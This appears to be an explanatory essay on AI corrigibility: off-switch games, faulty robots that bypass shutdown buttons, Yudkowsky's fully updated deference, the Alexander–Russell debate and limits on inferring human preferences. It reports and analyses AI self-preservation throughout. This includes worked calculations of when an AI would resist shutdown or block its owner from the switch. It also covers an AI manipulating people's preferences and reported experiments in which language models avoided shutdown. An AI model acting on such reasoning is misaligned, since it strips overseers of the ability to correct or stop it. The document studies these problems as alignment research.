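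In the simulations, a robot whose model of human preferences was missing features obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. A robot with superfluous features obeyed more than it would have with the right model, and still reached the maximum advantage. This happens because a robot uses features to make sense of orders. If it thinks people care only about price, it can understand an order for the cheapest item or the most expensive, but no preference in its model would explain an order for something in between, so it will never follow one. Milli and colleagues advise designers to include too many features rather than too few.

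The model also assumes that people's preferences never change. After 100 mornings, Nora will typically have named the back road 80 times and the motorway 20 times. If she then changes jobs and needs the motorway, the car will take about another 100 mornings to start favouring it, as long as it assumes that her preference is fixed. *Human Control* shows more generally that a system can shut down whenever it correctly judges that people need it to and still obstruct them if they change their minds. To rule this out, the system has to obey their requests to shut down and make sure that they are in a position to ask when they need to.

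### A faulty robot with a shutdown option

Ryan Carey, whose research MIRI supported, gave a more drastic example of misspecification in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. A robot can take a safe action, which is worth 1 to the human, or a risky one, which is worth either 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on a preference that only the human knows. The robot can learn about this preference from her orders. But in 10 per cent of systems, a programmer has made a sign error that turns the −50 into +54.

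A faulty robot always takes the risky action because it judges that action better whichever preference the human has. It does this even though it is uncertain about her preference and can learn from her orders. Rob, the hotel-booking assistant, was in a similar position once it was sure that Alice wouldn't dislike the hotel.

There is a 5 per cent chance that the robot is faulty and the risky action is bad for the human, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the human loses on average whatever she does. Even if every other case goes as well as it can, the average is −1.05.

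Letting her order a shutdown before the risky action takes effect does not help, because the robot also decides for itself whether to follow that order, and a faulty robot concludes that it has no reason to.

Carey then supposes that programmers have hard-coded the robot to shut down when told to. The human can now order the safe action, then order a shutdown if the robot starts the risky one instead. A sound robot takes the safe action, which is worth 1, and a faulty one shuts down, which is worth 0. The average value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so the game is once again worth playing.

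This works only while the robot has to pass through the point at which the human can shut it down. In the next version of the game, the robot can go round the shutdown button. The faulty robot knows that people occasionally give a wrong order (fewer than one in 100 in this model), so it concludes that the button can only lose it a reward. It goes round, and the game is a losing one again. A large reward for shutting down does not solve this, because sound robots then shut down as well and the human gets nothing. Utility indifference, which compensates the robot for what it gives up by shutting down, also fails if going round the button brings the robot even a trivial gain.

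The losses depend on Carey's choice of numbers. If the worst outcome were −20 instead of −50, the human would gain on average even without a working button. But the numbers don't affect why the robot ignores her. Milli and colleagues' first theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about her preferences are the right ones to have, given her orders. In Carey's game, the robot is mistaken about something it treats as certain, so no order can correct the mistake.

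Gleave, commenting on *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, replies that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. He adds that, as far as he knows, Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues never believed that their approach solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions. This is a fair defence of what the designers claimed, but it doesn't help an overseer who needs the shutdown button because someone made a mistake in the implementation. Gleave still thinks the problem is real. If an AI is convinced that you love vanilla ice cream, asking for chocolate won't change its mind, because it may think you are embarrassed by your plain tastes.

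### Erring towards obedience

Milli and colleagues knew that a robot's model of people would almost certainly contain mistakes. They recommended that robots eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers make them err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

They also suggest a way for a robot to detect missing features. The robot first obeys every order for a trial period. For each order, it checks whether it would have chosen the same action using a maximum likelihood estimate based on that order alone. If its model is right, the two actions should nearly always match. If they differ too often, the robot concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying permanently. In simulations, a robot with a trial period of ten orders did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

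But Nora's car would pass this test. There are only two routes, so a simple preference for one of them explains any single order. The car misinterprets Nora's orders, but the test only catches orders that the robot can't explain at all.

Carey objects that the fault may be in a part of the robot that the test does not examine. Suppose a robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always does the bad one when it acts on its own judgment. During the trial period, the human orders the good action every time, and the robot appears to predict her orders perfectly. After the trial, it always does the bad action. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will now ignore every order to shut down.

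Carey would prefer a small, simple shutdown module that programmers could rigorously verify, and that would work even if they had made serious mistakes elsewhere. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, and a slight incentive to keep it. He thought it was feasible to describe such a system within the same framework, but he did not do so.

Other researchers have tried to make robots better at detecting missing features. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that estimates how well any of the preferences in its model can explain what a person does. If none explains it well, the robot becomes less confident that it understands the person.

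They tested this with 12 people, who guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee over a table. When the task was to keep the cup away from a laptop, which the robot's model included, the robot became confident of the right explanation in 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When people kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the model did not include, the robot was rightly unsure of every explanation. But when they did this from a different starting position, some of their movements also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot became confident that those people were protecting the laptop, which is the kind of mistake Nora's car makes.

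Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as robots' models become richer, because a richer model is more likely to contain a wrong explanation that fits the human's input. They think a robot would then need much more input to find out that no single explanation fits all of it. This complicates the advice to include extra features, which make a robot more obedient early on but may also make it harder to notice if the feature that matters is still missing.

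### Misreading what people do

A robot can also resist correction when its model includes the right preference but it misunderstands how people act on their preferences. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. The person can put her next block on top or at the side. Only the side fits the shape she wants, but either position fits the other shape.

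The robot assumes that she places her blocks as if she were working alone. On that assumption, she would certainly choose the side if she wanted her actual shape, and would choose it half the time if she wanted the other. If the robot's initial belief in her actual shape is *b*, its belief after she chooses the side is:

2*b* / (1 + *b*)

If *b* is 25 per cent, her move raises it to only 40 per cent, so the robot places its own block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts one at the side and still completes the wrong shape. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, she can't stop it from building that shape.

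Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot treat the person's moves as signals that she chooses with its reaction in mind. A block at the side then means one shape and a block on top means the other, so she can correct the robot no matter what it believed at the start. They prove that this method is optimal only for tasks in which each goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it.

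*Human Control* gives an example in which a robot can do worse by correcting for a person's supposed errors than by obeying. The robot can gain slightly by manipulating its operator before she tells it which of three options she wants, but this may distort what she says. A robot that leaves her alone and does as she asks gets two-thirds of a point on average. One that manipulates her and then corrects for the distortion gets slightly more if its model of her is right. If the model is wrong, the robot loses two-thirds of a point, and she would have been better off if it had shut down.

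### Supervision that does not depend on learning preferences

Some recent models give a robot reasons to obey or disobey that have little to do with what it knows about people's preferences. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) use the example of a guide dog that refuses to step into a dangerous road. In their game, an assistant gains a point for blocking a harmful order and loses one for blocking a harmless order. Its best policy is to obey unless the order would cause harm, so it doesn't need to know where its handler is trying to go. But since it gains a point for every harmful order it blocks, it also has a reason to prefer situations in which the handler keeps giving such orders and never reaches her goal. Hornig and Mirsky call these safety traps. They show that the handler can avoid them if a safe route to the goal exists and both sides play optimally, but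 warn that real AI systems make mistakes.

In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an AI repeatedly chooses whether to act alone or ask, while a human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The human can change what the AI does only if it asks. In one simulation, the AI had to cross a grid using a fixed plan that would take it through lava. The human knew nothing about the AI's goal and, when consulted, picked a random move that avoided the lava. The AI learned to ask when it was near lava and to act alone elsewhere, and it reached its goal safely.

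The human was much less competent than the AI at the task overall, but more reliable about the lava. Penalties for unsafe moves gave the AI a reason to consult her, and knowing her preferences better would not have removed that reason. But the AI could not improve its own plan. If it could have learned a safe route, the penalty for asking would have given it a reason to stop consulting her.

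## Fully updated deference: learning first instead of deferring

The robots discussed so far stop deferring because of what they have already learned. In *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from around 2017 on the AI alignment website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that an AI might stop much sooner, because of what it expects to learn. An AI that expects to become fully updated, with nothing more to learn about people's preferences from the available evidence, could have a reason to resist shutdown now, while its overseers still know much better than it does what they want.

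### Three utility functions and a shutdown button

Yudkowsky's AI thinks that the correct utility function is U₁, U₂ or U₃, with equal probability. They differ so much that no outcome is close to optimal for all three. The AI also believes that if people ran things themselves, the outcome would score fairly well on the correct function, whichever it is. It comes to favour U₁ and starts acting on it, then sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ must be wrong, which leaves U₂ and U₃ at 50 per cent each.

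The AI could carry on regardless, gamble on U₂ or U₃, or hedge by aiming for the outcome with the best average score under both. Or it could shut down and leave the work to people. Let *h* be the outcome of hedging, and let *v*₂ and *v*₃ be what people would bring about if U₂ or U₃ were correct. The AI prefers to shut down when:

½U₂(*h*) + ½U₃(*h*) < ½U₂(*v*₂) + ½U₃(*v*₃)

The left side is what the AI expects from hedging, and the right side is what it expects from people. The right side can be larger even if people are much less capable than the AI, because they would work towards one goal while the AI divided its efforts between two. This is true only if the goals are hard to combine. If U₂ counted paperclips and U₃ counted staples, a universe half full of each would probably score better than anything people would do. But a realistic AI would have far more than three candidates, which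 makes hedging less effective and shutdown more attractive.

So far, the example supports deference. Yudkowsky then adds another option, in which the AI avoids shutdown, gathers as much evidence as possible, and only then acts on whatever the evidence favours.

Suppose Hana owns a disused airfield and has an AI to redevelop it. She wants one of four things there: woodland, a farm, housing or a solar park. The AI doesn't know which. It starts planting trees, and Hana runs for the off switch. The AI then rules out woodland and considers the other three equally likely. Building what she wants is worth 100 to her, and building anything else is worth 0. Hana knows what she wants, but she would be slow to build it on her own.

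| What the AI does | Expected value to Hana |
|---|---|
| Picks one of the three at random | 33 |
| Builds a mixture of all three | 40 |
| Lets Hana switch it off and do the work herself | 60 |
| Stays on, finds out what she wants and builds it | 100 × the probability that it finds the right answer |

Without the last row, the AI would let Hana switch it off. With that row, the AI prefers to stay on if it expects to find the right answer more than 60 per cent of the time, and it might find the answer just by asking her. At 90 per cent, staying on is worth 30 more than shutting down.

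The AI doesn't need to be confident that it can stop Hana from reaching the switch. If it fails, she still gets the 60 she would have got anyway, so it loses nothing by trying unless the attempt does damage. With an even chance of success and a 90 per cent chance of finding the right answer, an attempt is worth 15 on average. The AI would give in if it expected a struggle to do more harm than that. Arbital also notes that an AI whose goals are close to people's may have more to lose than to gain from a fight.

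### Why the AI would resist before it has learned

When Hana runs for the switch, the AI has only one chance in three of guessing what she wants. It agrees that she would do a better job than it could that day. Nora's car was most obedient at this stage, when it had the least evidence. But shutdown would also stop Hana's AI from learning more, so it compares the job she would do with the job it could do later.

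Yudkowsky concludes that an AI that can predict where its learning will lead will behave as if it had already got there. If people can predict that the AI will eventually want to act without interference, an AI that reasons as well as they do can predict it too, and he suspects even a less capable one might.

He and Nate Soares returned to the point in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe an AI that works out where its preference learning will end, then ignores people who are frantically trying to tell it that they made mistakes in that learning process. Such an AI might also manipulate people into expressing preferences that are easy to satisfy. Neth raises a similar worry about Rob, the hotel-booking assistant, who could change what Alice likes instead of learning it. If Hana's AI talked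 her into wanting a solar park, it would then be right about what she wanted.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their result might not hold if the robot had sources of information other than the human's decision. Such a robot might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

In the hotel example, with the widest range of possible values, asking Alice is worth 18 if she never makes a mistake, but only 15.4 if she gives the wrong answer one time in ten. Suppose Rob could find out exactly how much she would enjoy the hotel by reading her old reviews. Reading them and then deciding alone would be worth 18, so Rob would do better to take away her veto if she sometimes makes mistakes, but would gain nothing by taking it away if she never does.

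A robot can also learn by waiting for another chance to ask. In *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, Freedman and Gleave extend the off-switch game to 100 rounds and give the robot two possible actions. The robot proposes one, and the human tells it to shut down. In the original game it would comply, but with 99 rounds left it stays on, does nothing for the rest of that round, and proposes the other action in the next, in case the human values that action more than having the robot off.

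Freedman and Gleave's simple repair is to let the human say "wait" as well as "shut down". A perfectly rational human would say "wait" if the robot had anything better to propose. The robot can therefore infer from a shutdown order that it has nothing better, and it no longer has a reason to disobey. They also point out that their disobedient robots usually pause or become more cautious and are unlikely to go ahead with the action the human rejected, which is much less alarming than ignoring the human altogether. But the repair works only if the robot trusts the human to know when waiting is worthwhile. Hana's AI might think that she ordered a shutdown in a panic and should have told it to wait.

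### Preferences the AI cannot observe

A designer might try to remove the AI's incentive to learn first by making it believe it can't find out which utility function is correct. Yudkowsky argues that this would also remove its reason to defer.

Hana's AI was willing to let her take over because it believed she would build a farm if she wanted a farm and housing if she wanted housing. But if it believes that, it can learn what she wants by watching what she does.

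Suppose instead that the AI believes she would start the same way whichever project she preferred, perhaps by breaking up the runway. Watching her do that would teach it nothing about her preference. But breaking up the runway would have to be a fairly good move for any of the projects she might prefer, and the AI could do it faster than she could.

Or suppose that nothing she does has any connection with which function is correct. The AI then has no reason to hand over to her at all. Once it has collected whatever evidence there is, it averages over the candidates that remain and acts on the average, just as it would act on a single fixed utility function. So uncertainty that an AI can never resolve doesn't make it defer. (Whether its learning could ever finish is a separate question.)

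### The same problem with the learning rule

An AI that learns preferences needs a rule that determines which preferences it considers possible, how likely it thinks each one is to begin with, and what it infers from people's behaviour. Suppose Hana's AI infers what she wants from what she spends money on, and a salesman once talked her into spending a lot of money on solar panels. The more of her accounts the AI reads, the surer it becomes, wrongly, that she wants a solar park.

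Hana could ask the AI's programmers to change its rule so that it also takes account of what she says. But the AI judges this proposal by its present rule, which implies that she wants a solar park. It expects that under the new rule it would build her a farm, which it thinks she doesn't want. It therefore has a reason to prevent the change, just as an AI built to make paperclips has a reason to stop anyone from changing it to make staples.

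Yudkowsky thinks a correct learning rule is probably much simpler than a full description of what people value. But as of 2017, he knew of no formal proposal for one that had survived criticism. If someone found a correct rule, people could let the AI improve itself at any speed and would not need it to accept correction.

Without such a rule, the AI would have to share people's doubts about the rule it has. It would have to believe that its conclusions will be wrong even after it has seen all the evidence, including the evidence that people want to shut it down. This is hard to arrange because an AI normally takes account of any sign that it is wrong and then trusts its revised conclusion. Yudkowsky compares the belief it would need to a puzzle called Death in Damascus. You can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that whichever you choose will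 be the wrong choice. Some decision theories can represent this situation, and Yudkowsky suggests it only as a starting point for research.

### Paperclips in people's favourite colour

Scott Alexander gives a simpler version of the argument in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, which it thinks is probably blue. People try to shut it down, arguing that it isn't sure about the colour and that, if they were in charge, they would fill the universe with good things, many of them in the right colour. The AI asks what their favourite colour is. They say red, and it kills them all and makes red paperclips. Its uncertainty gave it a reason to ask about the colour, but no reason to let them switch it off.

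Alexander published replies from Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and from Yudkowsky. Russell objected that this AI could exist only if its designers had assigned zero probability to everything except paperclips in a few colours. He argued that a sensible design would start with a wide range of possibilities and gradually narrow them down. Even if that range left out people's true utility function, it might include one close enough to give them 99.9 per cent of the possible value. They would probably still be much better off than if they had relied on their own efforts.

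Russell also denied that learning first is an exception to the off-switch theorem. Staying on to observe people is an action like any other, so the AI can propose it and wait for an answer. It has a reason to ask if it is unsure whether they will agree, for example because it is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. If staying on is certain to be harmless, he doesn't see the problem.

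Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth collecting, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks that by then, any rule people currently know how to write will have led it to something far from what they value. Alexander does not say who is right, but he says the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

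Whether Russell can use the theorem this way depends on the same crux. The theorem assumes that the human decides by the same utility function the robot is trying to maximise. If she refuses to let it stay on and learn, staying on must be bad by that function, and the robot should agree to shut down. But in Yudkowsky's case, people decide by what they want, and the AI decides by what it will eventually infer they want, using its learning rule. If the two differ, their refusal doesn't show that staying on is bad by the AI's standard.

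Russell's figure of 99.9 per cent is reassuring only because it measures how good the result is for people. An AI's utility function could match people's on almost every point and still produce a terrible result if the AI sacrificed the one thing the function left out. For example, Hana's AI might know exactly what kind of farm she wanted but not that she cared about the stream running through it.

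They disagreed less about whether teaching an AI to learn preferences is progress. Alexander had written that it only moves the difficulty, since someone still has to get the learning rule right the first time. Russell compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where nobody can guess the answer but someone can write down a method and prove that it works. Yudkowsky agreed that a learning rule is progress towards an AI that never needs correcting, but he denied that it is progress towards one that accepts correction, because even an AI with a perfect rule would not let people change it.

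### If the AI's prior is right

Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, thinks that fully updated deference is really two other problems. The AI in Yudkowsky's example gives people's true utility function a probability of zero, which Vendrov says no supporter of preference uncertainty would want. He supposes instead that one of the three candidate utility functions is correct. The AI will then refuse to shut down only if it believes that people would do worse without it. Its refusal gets people more of what they want unless that belief is mistaken, and a more capable AI should make fewer mistakes.

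Vendrov accepts that a powerful AI could still be badly mistaken. Coding errors like the one in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* could cause this, but like Gleave, he doesn't count them against this approach in particular. A more serious worry is that competition rewards developers for building systems that act effectively, even if those systems' beliefs are less accurate. Vendrov therefore sees the problem as a wrong prior combined with competitive pressure.

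Whether Hana is better off depends on whether the AI's prior is right. Suppose the AI expects to find the right answer 95 per cent of the time, so it resists shutdown. If its learning rule is sound and the 95 per cent is accurate, Hana loses her veto but gets 95 on average instead of 60. If the rule leads it to build a solar park because of those old panels, and she wants a farm, she gets 0. The AI is just as confident in this case, and by its own rule it has made no mistake. Making it more capable would not help, because it would only work out sooner what the rule implies.

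If Hana had to decide in advance whether to give up the off switch, she would need to be more than 60 per cent sure that the AI's rule would lead it to the right answer. If the wrong answer would be a disaster worth −1,000, she would need to be more than 96 per cent sure. The AI might make the same calculation using its own estimate of the rule's reliability, and conclude that it may go ahead.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed with Vendrov that the problem comes down to learning the right values, but thought this made Yudkowsky's argument a good one. Uncertainty doesn't keep an AI correctable after it has seen all the evidence, so someone still has to design a learning procedure that would give the right answer with unlimited data. Many researchers expect to get this wrong and hope corrigibility will save them from having to get it right, but the argument shows that uncertainty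 alone won't make an AI corrigible. If Vendrov assumes that the prior is right, he assumes away the main reason for wanting an off switch. Vendrov largely accepted this, and thought any remaining disagreement was about how best to explain the problem.

Preference uncertainty could still be useful if AI systems are far from fully updated. Christiano is less excited about this because he doesn't expect the worst failures to come from uncertainty. People obviously don't want to be killed, so if an AI killed everyone, uncertainty about what they wanted is very unlikely to be the reason.

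Christiano also reported that Russell, in a discussion with him, said that working out what people want might be too hard even with unlimited data about their behaviour. Russell thought cognitive science might still keep pace with AI, so that developers would always have a model of human preferences good enough for the systems they were building. Christiano found this mostly plausible as a short-term measure, or if AI did much of the cognitive science. Vendrov agreed that it could provide more time.

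Russell's plan depends on developers being able to replace each model of human preferences with a better one, which is the kind of change Hana's AI resisted. The plan could therefore fail even if cognitive science kept pace, unless each AI was too weak to resist or its model was good enough that resisting did little harm.

### Whether the AI would be right to stop deferring

Some people accept that a fully updated AI will stop deferring and see nothing wrong with that. They think Yudkowsky is asking for something impossible, because he wants a rational agent to let people keep changing their minds and its own forever, without concluding that they are confused or lying. In their view, an AI that reasoned well would eventually know what people value at least as well as they could tell it. It would then treat what they said as evidence and defer only out of politeness.

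People who hold this view don't think the AI would become impossible to correct. If it was sure that people approved of its actions, but they were plainly terrified, it should be astonished. Proponents measure this surprise in bits of evidence, each of which doubles the odds in favour of one explanation over another. About 30 bits would mean that either a one-in-a-billion coincidence had occurred or the AI had failed to consider the right explanation. A good reasoner would assume the second and look for new explanations.

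This is a good answer if people's alarm surprises the AI, but the AI may think it already understands why they are alarmed. Suppose it expects people to object to one in five of the things that would benefit them. Each objection supplies only 2.3 bits of evidence, so it would take 13 independent objections to reach 30 bits. If the AI thinks that someone who objects once out of prejudice will keep objecting, repeating the objection adds almost no evidence.

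Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also thinks a request to shut down should affect what an AI expects. His dog would like to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when he says to. An AI might similarly prefer to stay on until someone asks it to shut down. The request is a credible sign that carrying on could be catastrophic, especially if people can say how worried they are.

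In Hana's case, the AI expects to find the right answer 90 per cent of the time. It would still accept shutdown if her alarm convinced it that staying on carried a risk of more than about 2.8 per cent of a disaster worth −1,000. But it could instead stop work, ask her what was wrong and stay on. Thorstad's argument therefore works best when staying on is itself dangerous, or when the AI doesn't trust itself to find out what is wrong.

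He adds that an AI that cares about respecting people's preferences may object to disobeying a shutdown order, whatever happens afterwards. The AI could still have that reason to obey after full updating, but it would not come from humility about what people want.

An AI can also know what people want and still make mistakes in providing it. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that an AI has a use for oversight if it expects overseers to correct either its goals or its errors in pursuing them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly noted in a footnote that a robot that knew the human's utility function exactly might still lack some fact about the world and choose an action that she knew would be disastrous. Hana's AI could be certain that she wanted a farm and still need her to tell it which field floods. How long this reason to defer lasts depends on how much she knows about the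 site that the AI doesn't.

### Agents that do not reason this way

Like the robot in the off-switch game, Yudkowsky's AI maximises expected utility and values learning, so Neth's objections to these assumptions apply to learning first as well as to deferring. An AI that turns down free information may not ask Hana what she wants, but it also has less reason to stay on to find out. An AI that doubts it will revise its beliefs correctly should give itself a lower chance of finding the right answer, perhaps below the 60 per cent at which it would resist.

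It is also unclear how to build preference uncertainty into current AI. Alexander points out that developers train most modern systems by rewarding good results, and that this process has no obvious place for a list of possible utility functions. Russell replied that this applies only to systems based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that people can program directly.

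Readers of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post that reprints the discussion from Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, disagreed about whether expected utility is a good model of real agents. One argued that it describes people, companies and language models badly, partly because it assumes that computation takes no resources. Another replied that it is still the best theory available, and compared rejecting it to rejecting Newton's theory of gravity because of its known gaps.

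Experiments on language models have not settled the matter. Thorstad discusses one in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models maths problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. But when researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. One of the original experimenters replied that confusion does not explain all the results, since some models resisted even after repeated explicit instructions. In any case, the models had problems to finish, and staying on would not have taught them anything about what people wanted.

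## Whether uncertainty about human preferences can last

Yudkowsky's argument concerns an AI that expects to finish learning what people want. Whether an AI could finish depends on identifiability, meaning whether the available kinds of evidence, even in unlimited amounts, could single out people's true preferences. There are good reasons to think that evidence from behaviour could not. An AI that learned only from behaviour would probably always have some doubt, but most of that doubt would give it no reason to defer.

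### One set of choices, many explanations

People don't always choose what they want. To work out a person's preferences from her behaviour, an AI also has to know how she turns preferences into choices, including her biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this process a planner. If R is her reward function, which scores actions by how much she wants them, *p* is her planner and π is her behaviour, then:

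*p*(R) = π

The AI sees only π and has to work out both *p* and R.

Suppose Tom drinks coffee every workday and never at weekends. His kitchen robot has watched him long enough to predict every cup, but at least four explanations fit this pattern.

| How Tom chooses | What he wants | What the robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| He always does what he most wants | Coffee on workdays only | Make coffee on workdays |
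| He always does what he least wants | Coffee at weekends only | Make coffee at weekends |
| He follows a routine, whatever he wants | Nothing in particular | Anything |
| He chooses well, except that work gives him cravings | No coffee at all | Throw the coffee away |

This always happens, because for any behaviour there is a planner that produces it whatever the reward function is. So behaviour alone doesn't rule out any preferences. Watching Tom for longer won't help, because the robot already predicts him perfectly.

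A scientist with several theories that fit the data normally chooses the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. By this measure, the absurd explanations are among the simplest. Once Tom's behaviour has been recorded, it takes only a few extra lines to write down the theory that he always does what he least wants. Reversing both what he wants and how he chooses also adds almost nothing to an explanation's length, so we can't use simplicity to tell his preferences from their exact opposite.

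A sensible explanation of a person's behavior would have to be longer because it would include the person's biases and how strong they are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations are always more complicated than the absurd ones, but this is a conjecture they do not prove.

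*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post by Armstrong, compares this to a theory of physics in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could count against the angels, but believing in them would do a physicist no harm, because the two theories make the same predictions. The uncertainty matters more for Tom's robot, because its two explanations call for opposite actions. If it starts out thinking that cravings are three times as likely as a real liking for coffee, it will still think so after a thousand workdays. A reader of the post gave a more alarming example. People who try heroin then behave as if they want it, so an AI might conclude that everyone wants heroin and avoids it by mistake.

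People nevertheless judge each other's preferences all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which they cannot have learned from behaviour alone. A designer could give an AI some of these "normative assumptions", and it might then be able to learn the rest. For example, Tom's robot could assume that what he says about coffee when he is calm is usually true. Tom could then settle the question by telling the robot, but its doubt would no longer be permanent.

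### Doubt that makes no difference

Even if an AI knew exactly how people choose, it would still have some doubt about their preferences. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions would still fit unlimited data of various kinds. Suppose Tom chooses perfectly and always takes coffee over tea. If tea is worth 0 to him, he would behave the same way whether coffee was worth 5 or 10.

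The robot doesn't need to know which. It should make coffee in either case, so it has nothing to ask him. Skalse and colleagues give a general test for whether doubt of this kind matters. Let *f*(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, and let *g*(R) be whatever the AI needs to work out, such as the best plan. The data are good enough if, for every pair of reward functions:

*f*(R₁) = *f*(R₂) ⇒ *g*(R₁) = *g*(R₂)

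Any reward functions that can't be distinguished using the data must have the same optimal plan. An AI in this position can be certain what to do even if it remains unsure of someone's utility function forever.

That can change if circumstances change. If Tom develops a heart condition and each cup does him 7 points of harm, the robot needs to know whether coffee is worth 5 or 10 points to him.

### Small errors in the model

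Real AI systems don't know exactly how people choose, and a slightly wrong model can lead to badly wrong conclusions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank every way of behaving in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart. If an AI is even slightly wrong about a person's discount rate, which is how much less she values a benefit when she has to wait for it, the preferences it infers can be about that far from her true ones. The same is true if it is even slightly wrong about what her actions lead to.

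The following example uses the same mechanism as theirs. Priya turns down a training course, and her behaviour shows that taking it would be worth −1 to her overall. The AI assumes that she values a point next year at 0.90 of a point today. One explanation is that the course would take 181 points from her this year and give her 200 next year:

−181 + 0.90 × 200 = −1

In fact she values next year's points at 0.91, which would make the course worth +1 on the same figures. An AI that settled on this explanation would attribute preferences to her that imply she should have taken the course.

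The AI might instead have settled on a loss of 1 point this year and no gain later, which gives the right answer at either rate. Skalse and Abate's theorems describe the worst case but not how often it happens. The two researchers suggest that designers might avoid some of these errors by ruling out implausible reward functions in advance, provided they don't also rule out the true one. Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), showed that some errors are harmless. An AI can be wrong about how noisy a person's choices are and still rank her options correctly, which fits what Milli and colleagues found.

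Better models of people also help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites an experimental study in which the errors shrank as the model improved. But Skalse and Abate, who wrote the paper, don't think anyone will ever eliminate ambiguity and misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

An AI with a misspecified model may have no doubts. If Priya's assistant takes 0.90 for granted, it can be confident and wrong, like the robot with the sign error in Carey's game. An AI will therefore not necessarily be uncertain about people's preferences just because they are hard to infer.

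### Other reasons for lasting doubt

People's preferences also change, and an AI may cause the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. Bob would rate this at −100 at first, but at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. An AI that goes by what Bob thinks at the time converts him, because over ten rounds it gets −100 once and +100 nine times, a total of 800. An AI that goes by his initial preferences leaves him alone, but if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would work to keep him one.

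Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count. Each one either risked influencing the person in ways they might not want or made the AI impractically cautious, and in many settings so cautious that it would do nothing. The payoffs alone may not determine which preferences should count, because influence that looks undesirable in one scenario can look desirable in another with the same payoffs. So an AI could know what a person wants now, and what they would want after anything it might do, and still not know which preferences to serve.

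Sometimes people may not yet have a preference for an AI to learn. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people construct preferences through interaction as well as revealing them. For example, a couple choosing music for their wedding may have no preference between two songs until they have listened to both and talked it over. If an AI helps them choose, it also helps form the preference.

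A person may also have no utility function for an AI to find. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values have no common measure. If he was right, there is no answer to the question of which utility function a person has. The paper also argues from the gap between "is" and "ought" that facts about how people behave don't establish how an AI should behave. An AI that wanted to do the right thing could therefore still have moral doubts after learning everything about people's behaviour.

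Finally, an AI can have all the evidence it needs without having worked out what that evidence implies. Neth notes that the standard rule for revising beliefs is NP-hard to follow, even approximately. More computing power would help, but the AI might still be unable to work out some conclusions.

### When doubt supports deference

An AI's uncertainty about human preferences helps an overseer only if her intervention would reduce it. If the AI can't resolve the uncertainty, then, as in Yudkowsky's argument, it averages over the preferences it still considers possible and acts on the result.

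Suppose Tom's robot is thinking of throwing away his coffee. It is 60 per cent sure that he only has cravings, in which case this would be worth 10 to him. If he really likes coffee, it would be worth −5. On average it is worth:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4

A robot that was certain the action was worth 4 would do the same thing. The alternative is to let Tom decide, and the value of that depends on what his decision would reveal.

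| How Tom would decide | Value of letting him decide | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Always correctly | 6 | Lets him decide |
| Correctly 80% of the time | 4.4 | Lets him decide |
| By tossing a coin | 2 | Throws the coffee away |
| He would object in any case | 0 | Throws the coffee away |

The robot is equally unsure in every row. It defers only if Tom makes the right decision more than 75 per cent of the time.

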